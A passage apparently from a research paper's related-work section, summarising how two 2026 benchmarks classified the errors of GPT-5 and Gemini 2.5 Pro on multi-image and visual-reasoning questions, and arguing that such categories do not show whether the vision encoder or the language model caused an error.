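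Other work on closed models sorts errors by the kind of mistake. *MMR-Life* (2026) examined 140 errors each from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on questions about several images, and classified 32% as reasoning errors and 12% as perception errors. *AdaptMMBench* (2026) attributed 42.3% of GPT-5's errors to faulty visual steps, such as zooming in on the wrong region. These categories don't show which component caused an error. GPT-5 might zoom in on the wrong region because its encoder represented the object's location poorly, or because its language model misinterpreted an accurate representation.
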